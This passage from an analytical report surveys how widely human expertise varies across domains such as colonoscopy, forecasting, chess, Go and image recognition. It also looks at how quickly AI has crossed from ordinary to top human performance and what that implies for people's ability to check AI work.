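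Test scores can also exaggerate a difference. GPQA Diamond is a set of hard multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that David Rein and colleagues released in 2023. Specialists in the relevant field answered about 70 to 81% correctly. People who had or were working towards doctorates in other fields scored about 22%, below the 25% expected from guessing among the four options.

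Rein and colleagues selected questions partly because outsiders had failed them, which is why the outsiders did worse than chance. If three people guessed at random on every question, and a test included only the questions that at least two of them got wrong, their recorded score on those questions would be about 17%, even though they knew no less about them than about the questions left out. The specialists' 81% has a similar problem, because the selection also favoured questions on which specialists agreed. The 70% comes from a separate group of specialists whom OpenAI recruited later, and is probably the better estimate.

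Specialists do outperform outsiders on GPQA Diamond, but the size of the gap applies only to questions chosen the way these were. The gap also doesn't measure how much better a top chemist is than an ordinary one.

### Endoscopists in one hospital

During a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the percentage of procedures in which they find at least one. Patients whose doctors have higher rates have a lower risk of bowel cancer.

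*Artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy improves adenoma detection rates in routine colonoscopy practice* (Ham, Lee and colleagues, 2025) covers four experienced endoscopists at a South Korean hospital, each of whom had performed at least 3,000 colonoscopies. Their adenoma detection rates were 19.0%, 21.4%, 40.7% and 45.7%. Five first-year trainees had a combined rate of 34.2%, well above those of two of the experienced doctors.

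Those rates include some procedures in which an AI tool highlighted suspected growths, but the tool doesn't account for the gap. Without the tool, the two better endoscopists together found adenomas in 39.2% of patients, and the other two in 19.3%. The trainees' rate was 27.2%, based on only about 80 procedures.

Differences between the doctors' patients could explain some of this, since older patients and men have more adenomas. The study did not randomise patients between doctors, though a nurse assigned them to rooms as part of the normal routine. Detection was also much more common when the inspection lasted at least six minutes, so part of the gap may reflect care and time rather than skill at spotting adenomas. Even so, a twofold difference is large among doctors who would all count as experts by their credentials.

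### Predicting the winners of website tests

In some fields, professional experience adds little or no skill at the task. Companies often compare two versions of a web page with an A/B test, in which they show each version to a random set of visitors and count how many buy something or sign up. Dooskin (2026), in *The Judge Knows When It Knows*, asked 15 practitioners with at least two years' experience of running such tests to predict the winners of 50 real ones. Versions A and B had each won 25, and all the results were statistically significant.

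The practitioners were right 48.5% of the time. They did no better on predictions they felt confident about (49.3%). A majority vote of all fifteen picked 24 of the 50 winners. With so few tests, their true accuracy could be anywhere from about 38% to 58%.

The fifteen judges agreed with one another far more than with the results. Dooskin calculates that they were statistically equivalent to fewer than two independent judges, apparently because they held the same beliefs about what makes a good web page. A company that measured its checkers' skill by how often they agreed would have concluded that these fifteen were competent.

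Dooskin works for Squoosh, a company that sells AI evaluations of web pages, and so has an interest in showing that human experts do badly. But an earlier survey by Ron Kohavi, a specialist in online experiments, had a similar result. More than 200 practitioners tried to predict the outcomes of eight tests, with a prize for anyone who got six right. They averaged 2.3 correct predictions, and nobody won the prize.

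An AI system can match the typical professional at this task by guessing at random. Neither study rules out that a few people predict unusually well, but a company can't consult them until someone identifies them.

### The domains side by side

Each ratio in the table compares the higher level with the stated low level. Only some rows use a competent professional as the low level, and the measures differ too much to compare the spreads directly.

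| Domain | Measure | Spread | Low level used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-complexity jobs | Amount of output | 1.5 to 1 | Applicant one standard deviation below the mean, compared with one above |
| Medium-complexity jobs | Amount of output | 1.9 to 1 | As above |
| High-complexity jobs | Amount of output | 2.8 to 1 | As above |
| Physics research | Papers over a career | 3.8 to 1 at the 99th percentile | Median physicist with a long career |
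| Physics research | Citations over a career | 7.5 to 1 at the 99th percentile | Median physicist with a long career |
| Research laboratories | Scientific productivity | Often 10 to 1 or more | Least productive researchers in the laboratory |
| Programming | Output, variously defined | 10 to 1, disputed | Average or worst programmer, depending on the claim |
| Chess | Elo rating | About 2,000 points | Beginner rated 800 |
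| GPQA Diamond | Questions answered correctly | 22% to between 70 and 81% | Skilled outsiders, on questions chosen partly because outsiders failed them |
| Colonoscopy | Adenoma detection rate | 19% to 46% | Lowest of four experienced endoscopists |
| Website A/B tests | Winners predicted correctly | None found: experts scored 48.5% | Random guessing, at 50% |

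## Why some domains have wide human ranges and others narrow ones

A chess champion is rated about 2,000 Elo points above a beginner, while Dooskin's practitioners predicted the winners of website tests no better than chance. Much of this difference comes from the tasks themselves.

In *Competence in experts*, Shanteau (1992) tried to explain why judgment researchers and cognitive scientists disagreed about experts. The judgment researchers had found experts making serious mistakes, while the cognitive scientists had found them better than novices in nearly every respect. Shanteau pointed out that the first group mostly studied experts who assess human behaviour, such as clinical psychologists, and the second studied experts whose subject matter is stable, such as physicists. In Shanteau's theory, competence depends on knowledge, personal traits, cognitive skills and decision strategies,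 but also on whether the task is suitable. The table lists the relevant task features.

| Experts tend to do well | Experts tend to do badly |
|---|---|
| Static material | Changing material |
| Decisions about things | Decisions about behaviour |
| Experts agree about the material | Experts disagree about it |
| More predictable problems | Less predictable problems |
| People expect some errors | People expect few errors |
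| Repetitive tasks | Unique tasks |
| Feedback available | No feedback |
| Objective analysis available | Subjective analysis only |
| Problem divides into parts | Problem does not divide |
| Decision aids common | Decision aids rare |

*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) summarises Shanteau's findings on which professions show real expertise. He found it among livestock judges, soil judges, grain inspectors, astronomers, test pilots, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, photo interpreters and insurance analysts. Experienced stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts did poorly.

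Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both the list of professions whose experts judge well and the list of those whose experts judge poorly. People in the same profession can be skilled at some of their tasks and not at others, which Kahneman and Klein call fractionated expertise and believe is the rule. An auditor may be good with accounts receivable but much worse at spotting signs of fraud, and weather forecasters predict rain better than hail. So an auditor could competently oversee one part of an AI system's work but not another.

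Shanteau's lists describe how well experienced people perform, not how much they differ. Grain inspectors, for example, might all be equally good. The features still help to explain the human range, because people can only outperform one another where there is something to learn.

### Feedback and regularities

Daniel Kahneman studied errors of intuitive judgment, while Gary Klein studied professionals whose intuitions were usually good, such as fire commanders. They expected to disagree but agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must contain valid cues, meaning signs that reliably accompany what is happening or about to happen. The expert must also have been able to learn those cues through long practice with rapid and unambiguous feedback. Confidence is a poor guide because people can't feel the difference between a skilled intuition and a mistaken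 one.

Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit met both conditions. They could detect life-threatening infections in infants before blood tests came back positive, though at first they could not say how. Crandall and Getchell-Reiter (1993) asked them about specific cases and identified the cues they relied on, some of which had not yet appeared in the medical literature.

Practice doesn't help if there are no valid cues. *Expertise in Decision Making* (Larrick and Feiler, 2015) gives the example of a financial analyst who brings the same knowledge to two tasks. The value of a company's shares is fairly predictable, because a simple rule based on earnings captures most of it. Changes in the share price are almost impossible to predict, because the current price already reflects the public information.

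Feedback matters even where good cues exist. Weather forecasters find out within a day whether it rained, and they get this feedback for years. Larrick and Feiler cite a 1977 study by Murphy and Winkler in which it rained 90% of the time when forecasters had put the chance at 90%. A clinical psychologist, by contrast, may never learn for certain whether a diagnosis was right.

Partial feedback can be misleading. A shop manager who sells out of a product knows demand exceeded the stock, but not by how much. Feiler, Tong and Larrick (2013) found that people in this position underestimate average demand, even with training and a reward for accuracy. Someone who checks an AI system but hears only about the errors customers report may likewise underestimate how many errors it makes.

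### Divisible problems and accumulated knowledge

If a problem divides into parts, an expert can learn and check each part separately, but weaker performers may gain more from the division. Larrick and Feiler describe an experiment by Kulatunga-Moruzi, Brooks and Norman (2004) on diagnosing skin diseases. Doctors saw a photograph, a written list of every feature visible in it, or the list followed by the photograph. Trainees were more accurate when they read the list first, probably because it drew their attention to features they would have missed. Family doctors and dermatologists were less accurate with the list than when they examined the photograph as usual.

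The list therefore narrowed the range by raising the low end and lowering the high end. That is useful if an institution needs many adequate checkers, but making a hospital's three best radiologists work from a checklist could reduce their advantage over their colleagues.

Knowledge that takes years to acquire widens the gap between novices and experts. Kahneman and Klein cite an estimate that a chess master recognises 50,000 to 100,000 patterns. Medical students start with the findings of thousands of earlier studies, then learn to apply them. Larrick and Feiler describe a 1994 study in which kidney specialists drew on basic science more than medical students did when both faced a complex set of symptoms.

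More years of experience do not always bring more skill. Hambrick (1998) summarises a review by Camerer and Johnson (1991), which found that training often improved predictions but further professional experience often did not. Full-time radiologists were no better than advanced medical students at detecting lesions in abnormal lungs. For that part of the job, the range of skill above a well-trained student was narrow, so a hospital could draw on many more checkers than its senior staff.

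Experts also differ more in finding an answer than in recognising one. According to Kahneman and Klein, Bobby Fischer and Garry Kasparov saw patterns in chess that other grandmasters could not find for themselves, but the others could see that the ideas were sound when someone led them through. Similarly, few people can quickly find the word that goes with "dive", "light" and "rocket", yet everyone accepts "sky" on hearing it. Where this holds, the human range is much narrower for checking the work than for doing it, and the checking lag may be long.

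### Low ceilings and selection

Some tasks leave little room for anyone to be better than competent. Aguinis, O'Boyle and colleagues found fewer extreme performers in occupations with a low ceiling on individual output. In highly predictable work, such as running the automatic trains in an airport, the best human operator is the one whose attention lapses least, because such lapses are the main reason people do worse than machines at this work (Kahneman and Klein).

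Selection can produce a narrow range even in a difficult task. Teams in the US National Football League choose college players in an annual draft, and the players they rate more highly tend to have better careers. Yet Larrick and Feiler, citing work by Massey (2011), report that no team is reliably better than the others at choosing. All the teams invest so heavily in judging talent that they do it about equally well, and the remaining differences in their results are due to luck. The human range is therefore close to zero if the low level is a competent professional, though it is wide if the low level is a novice. An AI system that matched one team's scouts would match nearly all of them at about the same time.

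### Tetlock's experts and the superforecasters

Political forecasting has several of the features in Shanteau's right-hand column. *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026) reports that in the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that highly respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the Cold War was going, and he began to collect experts' forecasts and score them against what happened.

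*Expert Political Judgment* reports on forecasts by political experts, who typically had a doctorate and averaged 12 years' experience. They barely did better than someone who gave each of three possible outcomes a 33% chance, and those with more experience were no more accurate. They did beat Berkeley undergraduates, but Kahneman and Klein report that on long-range political questions they were no better than untrained newspaper readers.

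Kahneman and Klein argue that the environment makes long-range political forecasting impossible. They ask what the 20th century would have been like if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. It would surely have been very different, but nobody could know how.

Tetlock and colleagues later ran the Good Judgment Project, a tournament in which people forecast more than 100 questions over a season of about nine months. They ranked participants by accuracy and called the best superforecasters. People who forecast over months get repeated feedback, and differences in skill can become visible over many questions. So the human range in the same subject can be wide when people forecast months ahead and almost nonexistent when they forecast decades ahead.

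Credentials are still a weak guide to accuracy at the shorter horizon. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers a 2022 tournament of 169 people, some superforecasters and others specialists in subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. On 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, the two groups were about equally accurate overall. *SSC Journal Club* discusses a study in which experts and non-experts predicted the results of experiments on how people respond to incentives. A short track record was more informative than expert status, since non-experts who did well on the first half of the predictions did as well as the experts on the second half.

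### AI against the superforecasters

ForecastBench, a test from the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters. It uses the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), averaged over all questions, so lower scores are better. The institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported scores of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best AI model, GPT-4.5, and projected that AI would match superforecasters in late 2026.

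AI likely matched superforecasters slightly earlier than expected. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute found that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters (*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*). The leading system, from Cassi AI, also ranked above superforecasters on prediction-platform questions, which often require judgment about one-off events.

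Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected to FRI's comparison in *Not So Fast* because the human forecasts all came from July 2024, when superforecasters worked largely alone and had little opportunity to update. They normally work in teams, which do better than individuals. FRI acknowledges that its comparison becomes less reliable with time and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

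*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) uses more recent human forecasts from the forecasting platform Metaculus. A team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by an average of 0.26 points a question, far too little to be statistically significant and down from about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still outscored every individual AI system.

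In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), who works with an AI forecasting company, thought that by August 2026 language models were close to competing with the best human forecasters on social and political questions, mainly because they can do a week's research in half an hour. A year earlier, de Neufville had written that they could not compete. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) writes that AI equals or beats top humans on traditional forecasting questions, but that nobody yet knows how well this carries over to other kinds, such as what would happen if a particular party won an election.

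These tests show that AI has covered the human range on short-term questions. But none of them compared an AI system's forecasts with the same forecasts after a person had revised them, so they don't show whether a superforecaster could still oversee the AI competently.

### Two kinds of narrow range

A domain's human range can be narrow because nearly everyone does well or nearly everyone does badly. In either case, AI can pass quickly from the ordinary to the best human level, but the two cases have opposite effects on people's ability to check its work.

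Nearly everyone can copy figures from printed invoices well. Suppose a clerk and an AI system each misread one figure in 1,000, and their errors are unrelated. If the clerk reads every figure before seeing the AI's version, they will disagree on about two figures in 1,000, and a second look will usually settle who was right. Both will misread the same figure only about once in a million. Almost anyone can do this check, so oversight capacity depends on how many people the company can spare. The main danger is that people who only watch the machine become less vigilant, as Kahneman and Klein warn.

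Where the world gives too little signal, nearly everyone does badly. Let *r* be the best probability anyone could give from the available information, and *g* the forecaster's own figure. The expected Brier score is

r × (1 − r) + (g − r)²

Skill cannot reduce the first term. The second is the penalty for missing the best available forecast. Suppose the evidence is strong, so that *r* is either 95% or 5% on each question. Someone who always says 50% has an expected score of 0.25, and the best possible forecaster has 0.0475. If the evidence is weak and *r* is either 55% or 45%, the scores are 0.25 and 0.2475. The gap between ignorance and perfect skill is then about 80 times smaller than when the evidence is strong.

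Weak evidence also makes it very hard to discover which forecasters are good. With strong evidence, the best forecaster's expected lead would reach twice its standard error after about four independent questions. With weak evidence, that would take about 1,600 questions, and few political analysts make that many long-range forecasts in a lifetime.

In such a domain, an expert title is little reason to trust a person's checks. A checker who cannot tell an AI's wrong answers from its right ones will reverse both at the same rate. On yes-or-no questions, this makes *c* and *f* in the earlier formula equal, so checking helps only if the AI is wrong more than half the time.

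Experts can even do worse than a formula based on their own judgments. Kahneman and Klein describe a 1970 study by Goldberg, in which 29 clinicians used personality tests to judge whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. Goldberg worked out how much weight each clinician gave to each part of the test and applied those weights to new cases. The formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they were based on, because they applied the weights consistently. In a meta-analysis of 136 comparisons, mostly from psychology and medicine, mechanical predictions were better in 63, human predictions in 8, and neither in the other 65.

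The formulas were often wrong too, so a machine can outperform people in a low-signal domain and still be unreliable. An institution can still score the machine's past predictions to decide how much to rely on it, if the outcomes are known in time.

### Narrow ranges that come from the test

A test can also make the human range in a domain look narrower than it is. If the questions are too easy, good and outstanding performers all score near the maximum.

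ForecastBench may have a version of this problem. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that half of the benchmark's questions from prediction platforms had a market price within five percentage points of 0 or 100%, so they were nearly settled. If the best available forecast for such a question is 2%, someone who says 5% loses only 0.0009 in expected Brier score. Forecasters also saw a market price for each question. On an index where always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100, FRI's baseline models typically scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Copying the price would have scored 70.9, compared with 75.6 for the superforecasters and 76.6 for Cassi's system.

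Much of the gap between weak and strong forecasters disappears when both see the market price. After correcting for the number of comparisons, Dominus found that none of 527 entrants demonstrably beat the price they were shown. This could be because the price left little room for improvement, or because the test had too few open questions to show who could improve on it. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* adds that the benchmark has only yes-or-no questions and does not test whether a forecaster can identify which questions to ask.

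Harder questions can help show why a range is narrow. If the original test was too easy, harder questions will spread people's scores out, as the 50 hard scans did with the hospital's radiologists. If there is too little information available to predict the answers, scores will stay close to what people could have got by guessing or using average rates.

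## How long AI has taken to pass from ordinary to best human performance

People were arguing about how quickly AI would cross the human range well before it matched experts at much besides board games.

### The narrow-band argument and the reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, argued in his essay *My Childhood Role Model* that all humans occupy a narrow band on the scale of possible minds. He placed the village idiot and Einstein close together, with a long stretch of lesser minds below them, though people tend to think of the two as opposite ends of the scale.

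The usual argument that AI would go quickly from mediocre to excellent in most fields is that human brains are nearly identical compared with other animals' brains, or with other brains that could exist. If only small differences in design separate a dull person from a genius, engineers who have built a machine to match the dull person should need little extra work to match the genius. On this view, the range of human ability looks wide only because people compare themselves with one another, and board games are an exception.

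AI Impacts, where Katja Grace and colleagues research the future of AI, replied that the human range is wide compared with the range of performance below it. On most tasks, people range from complete inability to world-champion level, and the best are often many times better than the mediocre. Similar design doesn't prevent such large differences. Human bodies are also nearly identical, yet the fastest runners are about twice as fast as mediocre ones over 100 metres and four times as fast over a mile.

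AI Impacts added that variation among humans is weak evidence of how fast AI will improve. Harmful mutations enter the human genome in every generation, and if some of them impair thinking, people will differ in ability however hard it is to design a better brain. Similarly, breaking a random part of a machine often makes it worse, even if the machine was hard to build. For the same reason, the similarity of human brains is weak evidence that AI will pass quickly from ordinary to best human performance. A brain-dead person's brain has much the same architecture as a healthy one, but nobody would conclude that an AI system at the brain-dead person's level was close to the healthy person's.

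The remaining evidence is the historical record. The time AI took to go from ordinary to best human performance on a task often depends on when we judge it to have reached each level.

### Chess, draughts and Go

Chess has the best records because both players and programs have ratings. AI Impacts first estimated, from a graph in a magazine article, that programs took about 40 years to climb from 1300 to 2800 Elo. The article apparently predates 1993, so the last part of the graph was a forecast, but it proved roughly accurate.

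AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) estimates that AI took about 49 years to cross the wider range from beginner to best human play. It counts from 1957, the year for which a graph by the roboticist Hans Moravec shows a program at about 800 Elo. Moravec gave no source for that rating, and a different graph shows a machine above 1000 Elo in about 1950.

The end point for chess is 2006, when the program Rybka 1.2 reached a rating of 2902 on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list, above the human record at the time, Garry Kasparov's 2851. The better-known date is 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Kasparov in a match, but one match doesn't establish a higher rating. A player rated 50 points below an opponent still expects to score 43% of the points and will win a short match fairly often.

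Chess programs improved faster in the later decades. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* follows the top program on the Swedish list from 1984, when that program was rated 1631. The leading program gained about 58 points a year from then until 2006, compared with about 31 a year between 1957 and 1984. If professional level begins at 2200, a rule of thumb that AI Impacts quotes, programs improving at the later pace needed about 11 years to get from there to Kasparov's rating. That is less than a quarter of the 49 years the whole crossing took.

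Chess programs kept improving after they passed the best human players. By July 2020 the best program was rated 3558, having gained about 47 points a year since 2006. That is 676 points above the highest human rating on record, Magnus Carlsen's 2882. A gap that size implies that Carlsen would score about 2 points in 100 games against the program, but the comparison is uncertain because programs and people earn their ratings largely in separate games.

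Draughts has no comparable ratings, so AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) relies on which people the programs could beat. Christopher Strachey wrote the first program in 1951. Programs reached beginner level in about 1956, and in any case before 1961. The end point is 1994, when Chinook beat the second-highest-rated player in history. Progress from beginner to top human level therefore took about 38 years, and at least 33.

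The start date for draughts is uncertain. AI Impacts' earlier article describes a program challenging a respectable amateur in 1952, but its later page dates the first beginner-level program to 1956. Both pages draw on Wikipedia, whose accounts of early draughts programs conflict.

AI took more than 30 years to go from beginner level to the best human level at Go, according to *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020). The first Go program dates from 1968. Early programs had no ratings because they rarely played in tournaments, but informed guesses, some by the Go programmer David Fotland, put them above human beginners by 1987. They may have reached that level much earlier, in which case the progression took even longer.

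The end date is more certain. In May 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked Go player, in a three-game match. Three games are weak evidence, but a new version that October won 89 of 100 games against the May version, which corresponds to a lead of about 360 Elo points. The October version was therefore better than Ke Jie unless the May version was about 360 points weaker than him, despite having beaten him. This assumes that skill is transitive, as any chain of ratings does.

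### Poker and StarCraft

*AI Performance on Human Tasks*, an independent project that took up AI Impacts' question, dates the passage from ordinary to best human performance in limit Texas hold 'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes, from 1997, when the program Loki played better than average, to 2015, when the program Cepheus became unbeatable. That is 18 years, but being unbeatable is a higher standard than being better than the best human. Polaris, a program from 2007, had already beaten a team of six professionals, though it narrowly lost to two others. If that counts as reaching the best human level, the passage took about ten years.

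In no-limit hold 'em, where players can bet any amount, AI took much less time to go from nearly matching professionals to beating them. In 2015 the program Claudico finished slightly behind a group of professionals, in what counted as a statistical tie. Two years later its successor, Libratus, beat four professionals by a wide margin.

AI took about 21 years to go from beginner to high professional level at the video game StarCraft, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (2020). The period starts in 1998, when the game was released with a built-in computer opponent that could see information hidden from ordinary players. It ends with DeepMind's AlphaStar beating MaNa, a strong professional who apparently came 13th in the 2018 championship circuit. AlphaStar played the sequel, StarCraft II, so the start and end points come from different games. The comparison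 also depends on how fast the program is allowed to issue commands, since a machine can act far more quickly than a person.

AlphaStar was still not the best player after it beat MaNa. In October 2019 DeepMind said that AlphaStar could defeat 99.8% of human players, according to Fortune's *Artificial intelligence can now beat nearly everyone at video game Starcraft 2* (2019). HotHardware's *DeepMind's AlphaStar AI Achieves StarCraft II Grandmaster* put the number of people who could still beat it at between 50 and 100. By that count, if overseeing AlphaStar had required the ability to outplay it, at most 100 people in the world would have qualified.

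### Photographs and eye scans

AI's fastest recorded progress through the range of human performance was in recognising what photographs show. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled images, and its annual contest asked programs to sort them into 1,000 categories. A program could make five guesses per image and scored if any was right. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) reports that AI took three years to go from the level of an untrained human to that of a trained one.

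To find out how well untrained people do on the ImageNet task, AI Impacts staff and a few friends tried it. The five of them scored between 74% and 89%, with a median of 81%. In 2012, AlexNet became the first contest entry to beat that median, scoring 84.7%, which was still below the best of the five.

The figure for trained human performance comes from one person. Two annotators studied the categories and practised on a few hundred images, and the better of them then had an error rate of 5.1% on 1,500 test images. In 2015 a system by Kaiming He and colleagues had an error rate of 4.5%. With only 1,500 images, though, the annotator's true error rate could be from about 4% to 6%. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* adds that around 6% of ImageNet's labels are wrong, so a small difference between two low error rates means little on this test.

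It also treats the same 5.1% error rate as average human performance. On that reading, AI reached the average level in 2015 and became superhuman in 2017, when a program had half the human error rate. AI Impacts, by contrast, has AI finishing its passage through the human range in 2015. Neither account shows how well a top performer would do, because hardly anyone practises sorting photographs into 1,000 categories. Many of the human errors involved telling similar things apart, such as breeds of dog, and a dog-show judge might have made far fewer of those.

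Diagnosing diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from images of the back of the eye is closer to professional work. Johnson, in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy*, averaged results for 14 ophthalmologists to get an expert benchmark of 82% sensitivity (the share of diseased eyes flagged) and 95% specificity (the share of healthy eyes cleared). If 1,000 people were scanned and 100 of them had the disease, a doctor performing at that benchmark would catch 82 cases, miss 18, and wrongly flag 45 healthy people.

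| Reader | Sensitivity | Specificity | Cases missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First program, 1996 | 88.4% | 83.5% | 12 | 149 |
| Average ophthalmologist | 82% | 95% | 18 | 45 |
| Google's program, 2016 | 97.5% | 93.4% | 2 or 3 | 59 |

The 1996 program missed fewer cases than the average ophthalmologist but raised more than three times as many false alarms. Whether it was below expert level depends on how much worse a missed case is than a false alarm. Johnson counts it as just below, and uses Google's program, which performed about as well as eight ophthalmologists, as the end point. The page gives the time between the two as about ten years, but its own dates are 20 years apart.

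Both levels in this crossing are ordinary expert level, so we can't use it to work out how long AI took to match the best ophthalmologists. The scoring would make that hard to measure, because the reference diagnosis was usually the pooled opinion of several experts, and a program that was right where the panel was wrong would lose marks.

AI can also perform worse in clinics than on stored images. Retinal Physician's *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy* describes the trial of 900 primary care patients that supported the first regulatory clearance, in 2018. The system had 87.2% sensitivity and 90.7% specificity. In Thailand, another system matched retina specialists but rejected 8% to 39% of images for poor quality.

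### What the dates say about the narrow band

| Task | Low level and date | High level and date | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner, 1957 | Above the highest human rating, 2006 | 49 |
| Draughts | Beginner, about 1956 | Beat the second-highest-rated player ever, 1994 | About 38 |
| Go | Above beginner, by 1987 | Above the top-ranked player, 2017 | Over 30 |
| StarCraft | Beginner, 1998 | Strong professional, 2018 | About 20 |
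| Limit poker | Above average, 1997 | Unbeatable, 2015 | 18 |
| ImageNet | Untrained person, 2012 | One trained annotator, 2015 | 3 |
| Diabetic retinopathy | Just below the average expert, 1996 | Level with experts, 2016 | 20 |

In four of five tasks, AI took longer to cross the human range than to reach the bottom of it, the opposite of what Yudkowsky's picture suggests. Chess and StarCraft programs played at beginner level almost as soon as they could play, then took decades to reach the top of the human range. Draughts programs took between four and ten years to reach beginner level and more than 33 more to reach the top. Go programs took at most 19 years to reach beginner level and at least 30 more to reach the top. Only ImageNet fits Yudkowsky's picture. Image classifiers existed by 1998, so AI took at least 14 years to reach an untrained person's level and then three to match a trained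 annotator.

The games may exaggerate the width of the range, however. A beginner at chess has barely learned the rules, which programmers gave to the machine, whereas an untrained person looking at photographs has had years of practice at seeing. Much of the gap between chess and ImageNet may therefore arise because the chess measurement starts from a lower level of human skill.

AI Impacts acknowledges that most of its cases are board games, and that general intelligence may behave differently, for example because training makes less difference to it. The records are also in years, while the argument is about how much work it takes to get from ordinary to best human performance. Strachey finished the first draughts program in his spare time, whereas AlphaStar played the equivalent of about 200 years of games in 44 days of training. If developers now put far more money and computing power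 into each year of work, AI should cover the same range in fewer years.

A hospital or a software company most needs to know how long AI takes to go from domain expert to top performer. The records for this last stretch are thinner, and the times are shorter. Chess programs took about 11 years to go from professional level to the top. No-limit poker programs went from a near-tie with professionals to a clear win in two years. AI Impacts estimates that AI took two or three years to go from the level of a weaker *Jeopardy!* champion to beating the best in 2011.

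### Human groups on Epoch's capability scale

All these systems did one thing. The models that people now want to oversee do many, and comparing them with people requires a scale that combines many tests. Researchers at the research organisation Epoch AI and at Google DeepMind built one in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which underlies the Epoch Capabilities Index. Each AI model has a capability *C*, and each benchmark (a standard set of test questions) has a difficulty *D* and a slope *a*. The model's expected score is

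score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Scores rise faster with capability, giving a steeper slope, when the questions are closer in difficulty. As with Elo ratings, the zero point is arbitrary. Because the method estimates capabilities and difficulties together, it can compare two models that never took the same test.

General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* added people to this scale by treating each human group as another AI model, using the groups' scores from published studies. It then estimated when AI reached each group's level by fitting a straight line to the three strongest AI models at each date.

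| Human group | Who is in it | Capability | When AI reaches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average human | Crowd workers and other non-specialists | 0.55 | December 2022 |
| Skilled generalist | Highly educated people outside their own field | 1.54 | February 2024 |
| Domain expert | PhD-level specialists and expert professionals | 2.54 | May 2025 |
| Top performer | Elite performers or the best recorded result | 4.53 | October 2027 (projected) |

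The distance from average human to domain expert is 2.54 − 0.55 = 1.99, and the distance from domain expert to top performer is also 1.99 (4.53 − 2.54). AI took 29 months to cover the first distance and is projected to take 29 months to cover the second. These times match only because the line is straight, so they are not evidence that progress was steady. The useful finding is that the distances are equal. On a benchmark with a slope of 1 where the domain expert scores 50%, the average human would score about 12% and the top performer about 88%.

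If that is right, the best people are as far above ordinary specialists as those specialists are above the general public. This gap is much wider than a narrow band would allow, but AI gains about 0.8 points a year on the scale, so it would cross the gap in less than two and a half years. In chess, AI took about 11 years to go from professional level to the level of the best humans.

The study also places a committee of domain experts at 2.97 on the scale, 0.43 points above a single expert. If AI improved by 0.8 points a year, an institution that replaced single checkers with panels would stay ahead of it for about six months longer.

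### Thin human data and removed benchmarks

Most of the human groups are based on two to four scores each. The top performer group is based on two, both 90%. One is from the top player on GeoBench, which tests the ability to work out where a photograph was taken. The other is from a three-time International Mathematical Olympiad gold medallist on the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems. We can't infer much from either score about the best surgeons, lawyers or programmers.

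A small change in those scores could move the projection a long way. Rearranging the formula gives

C = D + ln(s / (1 − s)) / a

where *s* is the person's score. With a slope of 1, a score of 90% puts someone 2.20 points above the benchmark's difficulty, and 95% puts them 2.94 points above it. At the projected pace, AI would need another 11 months to cover the difference. The study gives a 95% confidence interval of May 2027 to March 2028 for the final crossing, but this leaves out any uncertainty about where the top performers belong.

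The lower groups' scores have problems too. The skilled generalists' 22% on GPQA Diamond is low partly because Rein and colleagues selected questions that outsiders had got wrong. The generalists' 40% on MATH comes from a single computer science PhD student. The domain experts' score on MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark, is an estimate by the benchmark's creators. One of the committee's two scores measures how often finance experts agreed with each other, not how often they were right. The other, 35% on the research-level mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, is the share of problems that at least one of several teams solved in four and a half hours.

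The study also left out 8 of its 38 benchmarks, including HellaSwag and WinoGrande, which test common sense, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. Their designers meant them to be easy for people and hard for AI. When all 38 were included, the average human appeared more capable than the domain expert. Crowd workers mostly took the common-sense tests, which counted as difficult because AI models struggled with them, while the specialists mostly took hard science tests.

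When the study filled in missing scores by giving the expert groups full marks on any test where average people had scored above 90%, most of those groups moved back above the average human. Missing data therefore explains much of the strange result, but not all of it. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* acknowledges that a single number cannot really capture what an AI model can do, but uses one for simplicity.

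Removing the eight benchmarks is reasonable for a question about technical and scientific work, but the crossing dates then don't apply to tasks where ordinary people kept an advantage. On SimpleBench, one of the removed tests, nine non-specialists averaged 84%. A model past expert level in chemistry could still make mistakes that an attentive layperson would notice, so a good overseer need not always be one of the best human performers.

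The four dates are also for performance on closed-ended questions under controlled conditions. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab warns that a model at domain-expert level on benchmarks can't necessarily replace an expert at work, where problems are ambiguous and take longer. In some subjects, the dates may instead be too late. AI systems solved well-known open problems in mathematics during 2026, which suggests that October 2027 was too late for that subject.

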